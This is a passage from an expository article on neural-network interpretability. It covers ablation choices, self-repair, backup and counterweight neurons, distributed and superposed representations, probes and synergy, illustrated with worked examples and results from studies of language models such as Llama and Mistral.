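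### Why the problem can grow with the number of neurons

Each replacement can shift the input to later layers, and these shifts accumulate in a progressive ablation. Ten shifts of size 1 add up to 10 if they all point in the same direction, but typically to only about 3 if their directions are random, because they partly cancel.

An extreme case shows how this can produce a late collapse. Suppose that ten neurons each add 0.5 to the score for "yes", and that a fixed −5 elsewhere in the network cancels their total. Their activations are the same on every prompt, so they carry no information about the question. If the right answer normally leads by 3.2 points, zeroing k of them changes its lead on yes questions to 3.2 − 0.5k. The model answers everything correctly through six removals, but at the seventh it gets every yes question wrong, and accuracy falls to 50 percent. The curve looks as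 if the network had run out of backups, but mean-ablating all ten neurons would change nothing.

Pochinkov and colleagues compared replacement values in a progressive ablation of real models. They removed random attention neurons (coordinates of the attention heads' output, not feed-forward hidden units) in steps of 10 percent, and repeated this with three random selections. The table gives the percentage of tokens each model predicted correctly. Before ablation, Mistral 7B scored 60.1 and RoBERTa scored 73.0.

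| Value inserted | Mistral, 50% removed | Mistral, 90% removed | RoBERTa, 50% removed | RoBERTa, 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most common value | 51.3 | 11.7 | 52.6 | 6.4 |
| Mean | 49.7 | 10.8 | 51.1 | 10.5 |
| Zero | 48.0 | 9.5 | 48.7 | 11.2 |
| Activations from generated text | 17.9 | 4.1 | 16.1 | 2.3 |

The first three rows are similar at 50 percent because most of these neurons have activations centred on zero. Replacing the same neurons' activations with activations from unrelated text did far more damage. The evidence is mixed on whether the choice of replacement matters more as more neurons are ablated. In Mistral, zero ablation raised the loss by 0.14 more than peak ablation did at 50 percent and by 0.30 more at 90 percent. In RoBERTa, zero was worse than the peak value at 50 percent but better at 90 percent, so the best replacement can change with the number of neurons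 ablated, even within one model.

Unnatural activations probably also contributed to the collapse of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct after four units were set to zero, since its loss was then higher than that of a model that gives every token the same probability. Missing information alone can't explain this excess, which is about 2.5 of the 11.4 rise in loss. Repeating the 15 ablations with mean values would show how much of the rest depends on replacing activations with zero.

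### Self-repair

Later layers can also respond to an ablation in ways that reduce the damage. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated an entire attention layer of a language model that was recalling facts, another layer compensated. This occurred even in models trained without dropout, so a network doesn't need to be trained with missing units to develop the effect.

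McGrath and colleagues also found that late feed-forward layers lower the score of whichever token is currently most likely. This suggests one way repair could happen. If an earlier layer raises the score of "Paris" and a late layer reduces it in response, ablating the earlier layer also removes the cause of that reduction.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) traced part of this self-repair to late neurons that work like this, which they called anti-erasure neurons. They traced another part to normalisation, in which the model rescales its running representation before calculating the final scores. Suppose the representation is (3, 4) and the model divides it by its length, 5, to get (0.6, 0.8). Removing the first coordinate leaves (0, 4), which is rescaled to (0, 1). The second coordinate has grown from 0.8 to 1 although the neurons behind it have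 not changed. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single explanation.

Besides shrinking leave-one-out effects, self-repair can make a group look more than additive if the compensating neuron belongs to it. Suppose that neuron C adds 10 points to the right answer's score, and that neuron E offsets most of the damage when C is gone. E could do this in at least three ways:

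- **Counterweight:** E always subtracts 0.7 points for every point that C adds, so the score is C − 0.7C.
- **Dormant backup:** E adds ReLU(7 − 1.4C), which is 0 while C is working.
- **Parallel backup:** E always adds 7, but later layers cap the total, so the score is min(10, C + 7).

| Arrangement | Intact score | Damage without C | Damage without E | Damage without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
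| Counterweight | 3 | 3 | −7 | 3 | +7 |
| Dormant backup | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | +7 |
| Parallel backup | 10 | 3 | 0 | 10 | +7 |

In each case, C contributes 10 points directly but has a leave-one-out effect of only 3, and the pair's interaction is +7. With a counterweight, the intact network gains only 3 points from C, so the leave-one-out effect is accurate as a net figure, but with either kind of backup, it doesn't show that C can supply the full 10 points by itself.

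### Does anything switch on after an ablation?

In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Areeb Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair comes mainly from counterweights. In their account, these units already oppose the signal in the intact model, and an ablation only releases this opposition.

The researchers tested four models trained to follow instructions, one each from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each model judged pairs of statements, one true and one false, that differed in a single fact. For each model, the researchers kept only the pairs it judged correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs. They identified "core" neurons that strongly support the verdict, one in Llama and two in each of the others.

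Replacing the core neurons' activations with those from the opposite statement reduced the right answer's lead by 53 to 57 percent. Ahmad and colleagues describe this as the core's share of the effect. But the swap removes the original signal and also inserts the opposite one, like the counterfactual value in the yes-or-no example. If the effect is linear, removing the signal alone would reduce the lead by about half as much, a little over a quarter.

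They put every replacement value v on one scale, the dose:

λ(v) = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here m is the midpoint between a neuron's activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the opposite statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 is the natural activation, 0 is the midpoint and −1 is the opposite statement's activation. For the neuron that rests at 10, mean ablation is a dose of 0, but zero ablation is a dose of −10 on yes questions and +10 on no questions. In the real models, the dose from mean ablation averaged about 0 over a balanced set of statements but reached 5.1 on some pairs, because a small Δ makes the dose large.

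The researchers next measured units further on in the network, including feed-forward neurons and parts of attention heads. They chose units whose weights promote or suppress words such as "true" and "wrong". A unit's contribution, E, is how far the right answer's lead falls when the unit takes its value from the opposite statement. They found that this contribution changes with the dose given to the core along a straight line:

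E(λ) = own + γλ

"Own" is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and γ is how strongly the unit depends on the core. A counterweight has a negative γ. For example, one Gemma neuron contributes −2.1 in the intact model (λ = 1) and +1.1 when the core takes the opposite value (λ = −1). Each figure is the sum of the results for true and false statements. The line through these two points has a slope (γ) of −1.6 and an intercept ("own") of −0.5.

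Of the 81 units that the core could influence, 68 had a γ reliably different from zero. Of those, 52 opposed the core and 16 reinforced it, although this ratio depends on how the researchers chose the units. They fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then checked them at +0.5 and −0.5, where the typical error was 9 percent of a unit's full response range. This is good evidence against a switch that stays off until the signal has nearly gone, at least for these units.

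The law holds only for doses between −1 and +1, the range that occurs naturally. Below −1, the response levels off for most units. Zero ablation often falls outside this range, so the law may not predict the results of many published experiments.

In the models with two core neurons, Ahmad and colleagues compared disturbing both neurons with disturbing each alone. They report that at low dose, the later units' response to the joint disturbance exceeded the sum of their responses to the single ones. This was true in Mistral, but in Gemma the average response to a full swap was 0.43 for both neurons together, slightly less than the sum of 0.34 and 0.13 for each alone. These figures measure compensation, not damage. Extra compensation would tend to make the joint damage smaller than the sum of the single effects, so the Mistral result is not evidence that its two core neurons are backups for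 each other.

The claim is also narrow in scope. The main experiments cover one task with a one-word answer, and the researchers leave open whether the law applies to longer text. They estimate that normalisation accounts for at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because a swap need not shrink the representation as deletion does. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads they could test on the "Mary and John" task followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. They also acknowledge that some units might be dormant backups, which are unconnected to the signal in the intact model and become active only after an ablation.

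### Telling parallel backups from a downstream response

Ablating every subset of C and E can't distinguish a dormant backup from a parallel one, because each ablation causes the same damage in either case. Measuring how much E's effect grows after C is removed doesn't help either, because this growth is the interaction between the two neurons, which is 7 in all three arrangements. Gong and colleagues use this growth to find backups and have applied their method to eight models outside the GPT-2 family. The method is a good way to find E, but it doesn't show how E works.

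The order of the layers sometimes shows whether the remaining neurons changed in response to an ablation, without another experiment. A neuron can't respond to the removal of another neuron in the same layer or a later layer. The strongest of the six "an" neurons in Llama-3.1-8B is in the last of their six layers, so the other five can't have changed in response to its removal. Two of them can still produce most of its effect, so at least part of the backup in this group is parallel.

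When E comes after C, a researcher can also remove C while holding E at its intact activation, or lower C gradually and record what E adds to the score.

| Arrangement | Damage without C, E free to respond | Damage without C, E held fixed | E's output with C at 10, 5 and 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterweight | 3 | 10 | −7, −3.5, 0 |
| Dormant backup | 3 | 10 | 0, 0, 7 |
| Parallel backup | 3 | 3 | 7, 7, 7 |

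Holding E fixed distinguishes the parallel backup from the two downstream responses, the counterweight and the dormant backup. Setting C to a series of graded values then distinguishes those two from each other. These values should stay within the range of C's natural activations, because a value outside it could make E respond in a way it normally never would.

If the compensating neuron is unknown, a researcher can ablate C while holding all later units fixed, including the normalisation factor. This measures C's direct effect on the output, while an ordinary ablation measures its total effect. A difference between the two effects shows that later units matter, but the direct effect can't replace the total effect. In the "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, for example, the attention head acts only through a later neuron, so its direct effect is zero even though the circuit can't work without it.

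Holding units fixed can also create an unnatural state. In the counterweight example, E still subtracts 7 points to offset a signal that no longer exists, which leaves the right answer with a score of −7. The procedure also doesn't isolate C's own contribution. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the effect measured by activation patching includes interactions with the states of other components. They found that changing the estimator or the units of analysis to remove these interactions fails in predictable ways. In the GPT-2 circuit for the "Mary and John" task, components whose importance depends on others either went undetected or looked more important than they were.

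## From joint responsibility to distributed representation

A group of neurons can pass every test so far and still not represent anything. Researchers who conclude that it carries a distributed representation often reason like this:

1. Ablating the whole group badly damages the behaviour.
2. Ablating any one member does little.
3. Therefore the group carries a distributed representation.

The premises describe the damage caused by ablation, which doesn't establish what the neurons represent. A researcher also has to show that the group's activity varies with some particular content that later layers use, such as the sum of two numbers, and that the pattern across the group carries this content, rather than each neuron carrying it on its own. The ten neurons that each added 0.5 to the score for "yes" on every prompt satisfy both premises but carry no information about the question.

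At least four other arrangements can satisfy both premises too. The table gives a measurement that separates each one from a distributed code.

| Rival explanation | Measurement | Result if the rival is right | Result if the code is distributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies of one local signal | Keep, or decode from, one neuron at a time | One neuron does as well as all of them | One neuron narrows down the content without settling it |
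| Specialists for different prompts | Each neuron's effect on each prompt | Large on a few prompts and zero on the rest | Several neurons have some effect on each prompt |
| Machinery that every task needs | Damage to other tasks, and the kind of errors | Unrelated tasks fail and the output is incoherent | Wrong answers resemble the right one |
| Successive steps of one computation | Change a few neurons at a time and compare the new answers | Different neurons change different parts of the reasoning | Every change affects the same content |

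### Copies and specialists

Decoding from subsets means training a separate classifier, called a probe, to read the content from only some of the neurons. In the four-neuron code for six objects, a probe can identify the object one time in three from one neuron, two times in three from two, and every time from three. If the neurons were exact copies, accuracy would stop rising after the first one. Noisy copies are harder to tell apart from a distributed code, because averaging several of them also improves accuracy.

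Copying and distribution can occur together. *Redundant representations help generalization in wide neural networks* (2021) found that any large enough chunk of the last layer of a wide image classifier holds almost all the information in the whole layer, and that the chunks differ only by independent noise. Each copy is a whole group of neurons, so a network can have several copies of a distributed code. *Shannon observables* (2025) found a similar mixture in networks that process images of digits. Pairs of neurons carried partly different information about the digit, but little of that information depended on any particular neuron. The "an" neurons in Llama, which are partial backups for one another, also fall between pure copying and pure distribution.

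Specialist neurons can look like a distributed code when researchers average ablation effects over prompts. If twenty neurons are each essential for a different 5 percent of prompts, each has a leave-one-out effect of 5 percentage points, and ablating all twenty reduces accuracy from 100 percent to zero. But the neurons share no content, and each prompt depends on only one of them.

Arithmetic in language models looks partly like this. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) studied four models on prompts such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers were enough to preserve most of the model's performance. Many of these neurons respond to simple numerical patterns, which the researchers call heuristics. One neuron is highly active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180. An automatic procedure matched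 91 percent of the most important neurons to at least one heuristic. Ablating the neurons for one heuristic reduced accuracy more on prompts where that heuristic applies than on others.

These neurons are not pure specialists, though, because several heuristics apply to each prompt and each slightly raises the score of the right answer. A neuron for answers between 150 and 180 and another for answers ending in 8 would together leave only 158, 168 and 178. A few more such neurons could narrow these to 158, although each also helps produce many other answers. This is close to Hinton and colleagues' definition of a distributed representation. Per-prompt effects can therefore rule out specialists that work alone, but specialists with overlapping ranges may form a distributed code.

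### Shared machinery and successive steps

A group may be necessary because it supplies something that every task needs, which may be why removing four units from a small Llama model left it unable to produce language. The simplest check is to test unrelated tasks, but the type of error also helps. When Hinton and colleagues removed one unit from their network of words, most of its errors were the exact meaning of another word, which is expected if a damaged pattern comes to resemble a neighbouring one. Errors such as strings of slashes don't show which content is missing.

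A researcher can also copy the group's activations from one prompt to another. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, identified neurons that matter for arithmetic whether a problem appears in symbols, words or computer code. When a Llama model solved a problem in one format but not in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful run to the failed one. This corrected more than 97 percent of the wrong answers for addition and subtraction.

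A general boost to arithmetic could also correct wrong answers, so this figure alone does not show that the activations carry the answer. A control that copies activations from a problem with different numbers can separate the two explanations. If the group carries the answer, the copied activations should favour the other problem's answer. If the group only boosts arithmetic in general, the model should still solve the problem in the prompt.

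Successive steps are harder to recognise. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, a model might first get from Dallas to Texas, then from Texas to Austin. If one neuron performed each step, removing either would break the behaviour, and the group would fail the second premise. But if several neurons share each step, no single neuron is necessary, even though the group carries two contents in sequence rather than one spread across all its members.

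In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced 257 influential neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted these into six clusters, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They then multiplied each cluster's activations by a factor between −4 and 4. Suppressing the Texas cluster made the model name the capitals of other states. Every cluster except the one for the general idea of a state changed the top answer in a way that fitted its supposed role.

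This is evidence that different neurons carry different steps, although the researchers chose the 23 neurons by hand and show one multiplier per cluster. They tested one neuron from the "say a capital" cluster more systematically, on 50 questions about different cities. For most of the questions, changing the neuron's activation could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from Austin to Texas. The model still produced the intermediate answer but failed at the next step, which would be surprising if all the neurons jointly encoded only the final answer.

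### Contents that lie along directions

All of these tests change whole neurons, but a content may not correspond to any set of neurons. The activations of *n* neurons are the coordinates of a point in an *n*-dimensional activation space. A network can represent each content as a direction in that space, and later layers can recover the content from how far the point lies along that direction.

Suppose two neurons encode how French a text is along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and how much it resembles a question along (0.8, −0.6). For a French question with strength 5 on both, the activations are 5 × (0.6, 0.8) + 5 × (0.8, −0.6) = (7, 1). Later layers read the strength of either property by multiplying each activation by the matching coordinate of that property's direction and adding the results. For French, this gives 0.6 × 7 + 0.8 × 1 = 5.

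| Intervention | Activations | French | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (7, 1) | 5 | 5 |
| Set neuron 1 to 0 | (0, 1) | 0.8 | −0.6 |
| Set neuron 2 to 0 | (7, 0) | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Set both to 0 | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Remove the French direction | (4, −3) | 0 | 5 |

Ablating neurons cannot remove French and leave the question intact. Ablating the French direction can, by subtracting 5 × (0.6, 0.8) from the activations. A researcher who ablated both neurons would correctly find that the network needs them to recognise French, but part of the damage would come from losing the question. Ablating a subspace means removing several directions at once.

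Ablating a direction has its own drawbacks. The researcher first has to find the direction, usually from labelled examples, and may find one that the network doesn't use. The ablation can also produce unnatural activations. In the example, it sets neuron 2 to −3, which a ReLU neuron can never produce.

Both neurons in the example are polysemantic, meaning that each helps represent more than one content. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines the term causally, calling a neuron polysemantic if it is highly active for two distinct concepts and changing its activation affects the model's behaviour for both.

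Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that rotating perpendicular directions away from the neuron axes is enough to make neurons polysemantic, which is all the example does. Polysemantic neurons are therefore not proof of superposition, though they are often taken as a sign of it. In superposition, a network represents more contents than it has neurons, so some directions have to overlap, and even ablating a direction affects other contents. If three directions lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, removing one also removes a quarter of the signal along each of the other two.

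### Twenty-eight neurons that add

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*, combined neurons and directions to study how Llama-3.1-8B answers questions such as "What month is six months after August?". They found that the model adds the numbers first, 6 + 8 = 14, and converts 14 to February in later layers. Much of the addition happens in the feed-forward part of layer 18, where they selected 28 of the 14,336 neurons in three steps:

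1. They used distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace by trial. The method copies the part of the activations inside a candidate subspace from one prompt to another, and adjusts the subspace until the copying changes the answer as predicted.
2. Each neuron adds to the model's running representation along its own output vector, d. They measured how much of this vector lies in the subspace for the answer, using ω = ‖Rd‖ / ‖d‖, where Rd gives the vector's coordinates in the subspace. A value of 1 means that the vector lies entirely inside, and 0 means that it has no part in it.
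3. They kept the neurons with ω above 0.4 on the addition task, a threshold they chose by eye. Repeating the selection for weekdays, months and hours gave subsets of the same 28, apart from one extra neuron for hours.

The selection didn't use ablation damage, so the ablation results are a separate test. The table gives accuracy in percent. For weekdays, months and hours, it covers questions that look ahead by at most one full cycle.

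| Task | Intact | Only the 28 active in layer 18 | The 28 set to zero | Signs of the 28 reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Addition | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on addition by 70 points, while zeroing the layer's other 14,308 feed-forward neurons lowered it by only 8. Group size therefore can't explain the larger drop. Accuracy stayed above chance without the 28, so other parts of the model can do some of the computation.

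However, the group is not always sufficient. Feucht and colleagues also tried two rephrasings each for weekdays, months and hours. On one question about the time of a flight, the intact model's accuracy was 39.5 percent. It fell to 20.3 percent with only the 28 neurons active and to 23.0 percent without them.

Each neuron's activation rises and falls as the sum increases, with a period of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100. The activation of a neuron with period 10 depends only on the sum's last digit, so it is the same for 4, 14 and 24. Fourier analysis represents each cycle as positions around a circle, and each neuron writes to the plane containing the circle for its period. The outputs of neurons with the same period add up to a vector that points to the sum's position on that circle.

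For 18 + 4, the neurons with period 2 indicate an even number, and those with periods 5, 10 and 20 all indicate 2. No neuron stands for 22, and each helps to encode many other sums, as in a distributed representation. But these four periods can't distinguish 2, 22 and 42. Neurons with periods of 50 and 100 could, but they were almost inactive on this prompt, so something else in the model must help. Feucht and colleagues suspect that their threshold excluded some neurons with long periods.

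Most of the rival explanations fit the evidence poorly. Neurons with different periods write to perpendicular planes, so they are not copies of one another. All 28 are in the same layer, so none can depend on another's output. The errors also fit the proposed code. When the researchers zeroed only the two period-2 neurons, which distinguish odd from even, probability moved from the right answer to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity. Reversing all 28 signs does more damage than zeroing because it moves an arrow to the opposite side of its circle, where, for example, a sum ending in 4 looks like one ending in 9.

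To test whether the subspace carries the sum, Feucht and colleagues copied it from questions about months into ordinary additions. After copying from "six months after August", for example, they expected the model to answer 14. In more than 60 percent of cases, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never named a month. This is strong evidence that the copied content is a number. It doesn't show that the 28 neurons carry all of it, because the experiment replaced a subspace of the model's running representation, which earlier layers also contribute to.

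They also changed the activations directly along the Fourier directions they had found for addition. On average this moved answers to the intended month, weekday or hour, but the signal had to be ten times its natural strength, and the method largely failed on some prompts, including "three months after January". So the directions influence the answer but don't fully control it. The experiments cover only one model and questions that require adding.

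### What a probe can read and what the network uses

A successful probe shows that information is present in the activations, but the network may not use it. On the scale of claims that Shi and colleagues propose, this finding is near the lower end, and claims near the upper end require an intervention. *Analyzing Individual Neurons in Pre-trained Language Models* (2020) used probes to conclude that information about verbs is spread across many neurons and information about interjections across fewer, but this shows only where a probe can find the information.

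Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the neurons most useful for decoding a property can differ from those that most affect the model's predictions. They used "neurons" to mean the 768 coordinates of a word's representation in the multilingual model M-BERT, rather than feed-forward hidden units. They ranked these coordinates by relevance to grammatical properties such as gender and tense, using two kinds of probe and a simple comparison of average activations. One probe's ranking was the best for decoding from small sets, but the simple comparison was better at finding coordinates that changed the model's predictions.

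Zeroing was a poor way to find those coordinates. In most cases, the researchers could zero about 400 coordinates in layer 2 without changing the model's error rate. With 600 to 700 gone, most errors were meaningless punctuation instead of words with the wrong gender or tense. They then tried shifting activations from the average for one gender towards the average for the other. For 50 coordinates in layer 2, tested on Spanish gender, the results were:

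| Intervention | Wrong predictions | Right word in the wrong gender |
|---|---|---|
| Set to zero | 1% | 0% |
| Shift towards the other gender | 49% | 37% |

The shift revealed content that zeroing missed. But it was up to eight times the difference between the two averages, so it shows that the model can respond to these coordinates without showing how much it normally relies on them.

Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared decoding with ablation in four image classifiers. In each layer, they divided the units into 16 equal groups by their selectivity for a class and their average activity. They trained a probe on each group, then zeroed the group and recorded how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking. The probes did best with highly selective units, including those that respond less to the class than to other classes. Ablation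 did the most damage when the units were both selective for the class and highly active. In one layer of AlexNet, zeroing that group lowered the bookcase class by nearly 300 places.

Hayne and colleagues concluded that probes only partly identify the units a network uses. That is probably right, but zero ablation exaggerates the difference between the units probes identify and the units the network uses. A unit that responds to everything except bookcases is already close to zero when the image shows a bookcase, so setting it to zero changes little, even though its low activation could be evidence for a bookcase. To test this, a researcher would have to raise the unit's activation on bookcase images, as Mueller recommends activating neurons where they are normally inactive.

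### Synergy in information theory

Earlier we saw that "synergy" can mean an interaction of either sign. Information theory uses the word for something else again, namely information that two sources provide only together. The information that neurons X₁ and X₂ carry about a content Y has four parts:

I(Y; X₁, X₂) = redundant + unique to X₁ + unique to X₂ + synergistic

Redundant information is available from either neuron. We can relate these parts to ablation using a question whose answer is yes half of the time, which is 1 bit of information. We measure damage as the fall in accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1. In the last row, the behaviour is a fixed response that the model should give on every prompt.

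| Two neurons | Redundant information | Synergistic information | Interaction in damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both are on for yes, and later layers answer yes if either is on | 1 bit | 0 | +0.5 |
| The answer is yes when exactly one is on, and later layers use this rule | 0 | 1 bit | −0.5 |
| The same activations, but later layers ignore both neurons | 0 | 1 bit | 0 |
| Both are always on, and the behaviour needs at least one | 0 | 0 | +1 |

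In the first two rows, redundancy goes with backups and synergy goes with jointly required neurons, but the other two rows show that these pairings don't always hold. Synergy is a statistical property of activations in the intact network, so it can exist even if nothing uses the information. An interaction under ablation depends on how the network responds when neurons are removed, and it can occur even between neurons whose activations never vary.

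Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026), in *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, measured synergy between attention heads in several language models. While a model generated 100 tokens, they recorded the length of each head's output vector at each token. For every pair of heads, they estimated how much synergistic information in these lengths persisted from one token to the next. Pairs in the middle layers were mostly synergistic, while pairs in the early and late layers were mostly redundant. In Pythia-1B, this pattern was absent early in training and emerged gradually.

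The content Y in this calculation is the heads' own activity at the next token, not an answer or a concept. Using only the output's length also discards its direction. The outputs (3, 4) and (4, 3) both have length 5, even if they represent different things. The researchers acknowledge that length is a simplification and that they did not analyse feed-forward neurons.

In separate experiments, removing heads in order from the most synergistic changed the models' predictions more than removing them in five random orders. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter of the heads also reduced accuracy on mathematics problems more than adding it to random or highly redundant heads. The synergistic heads matter, but their synergy may not be the reason, because they are concentrated in the middle layers. Random heads from those layers would be a better control. The experiments also do not compare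 the damage from joint removal with the damage from removing heads individually, so they do not measure how the heads interact under ablation.

### Are neurons the right unit?

The main argument against using neurons as the unit of analysis is superposition. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) explains that a network representing more contents than it has neurons can't assign a separate neuron to each, so neurons have to respond to several. Many researchers therefore analyse features instead, often with a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs the activations from a large set of learned directions, using only a few at a time.

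Arora and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on neurons too soon. They looked for circuits in Llama-3.1-8B that choose between singular and plural verbs, as in "The parents are". Under mean ablation, about 200 neurons came close to perfect scores for both sufficiency and necessity, roughly matching circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The same neuron at different positions in the text is counted separately.

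Two changes made neurons competitive. The first was to treat the hidden units of feed-forward layers as the neurons, instead of the layers' outputs, which much earlier work had used. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. Arora and colleagues suggest this is because the nonlinear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which gives individual units a special role that the outputs lack. The second was a better method of estimating each neuron's influence, which closed most of the remaining gap.

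Learned features reconstruct the activations imperfectly, so a circuit made of them leaves some error unexplained. Shi and colleagues also cite a comparison in which sparse autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several tests. A good score on those tests is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the learned features.

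The results for verbs are a good reason to use neurons to locate a behaviour, but they don't refute the argument from superposition. A group of 200 neurons is small for the whole model but large for a choice between two verb forms, so the circuit could still use a distributed code. Each of its neurons could also represent other things in other sentences. To test that, researchers would need to change the same neurons on unrelated tasks and compare the effects with those of changing only the direction that separates singular from plural.
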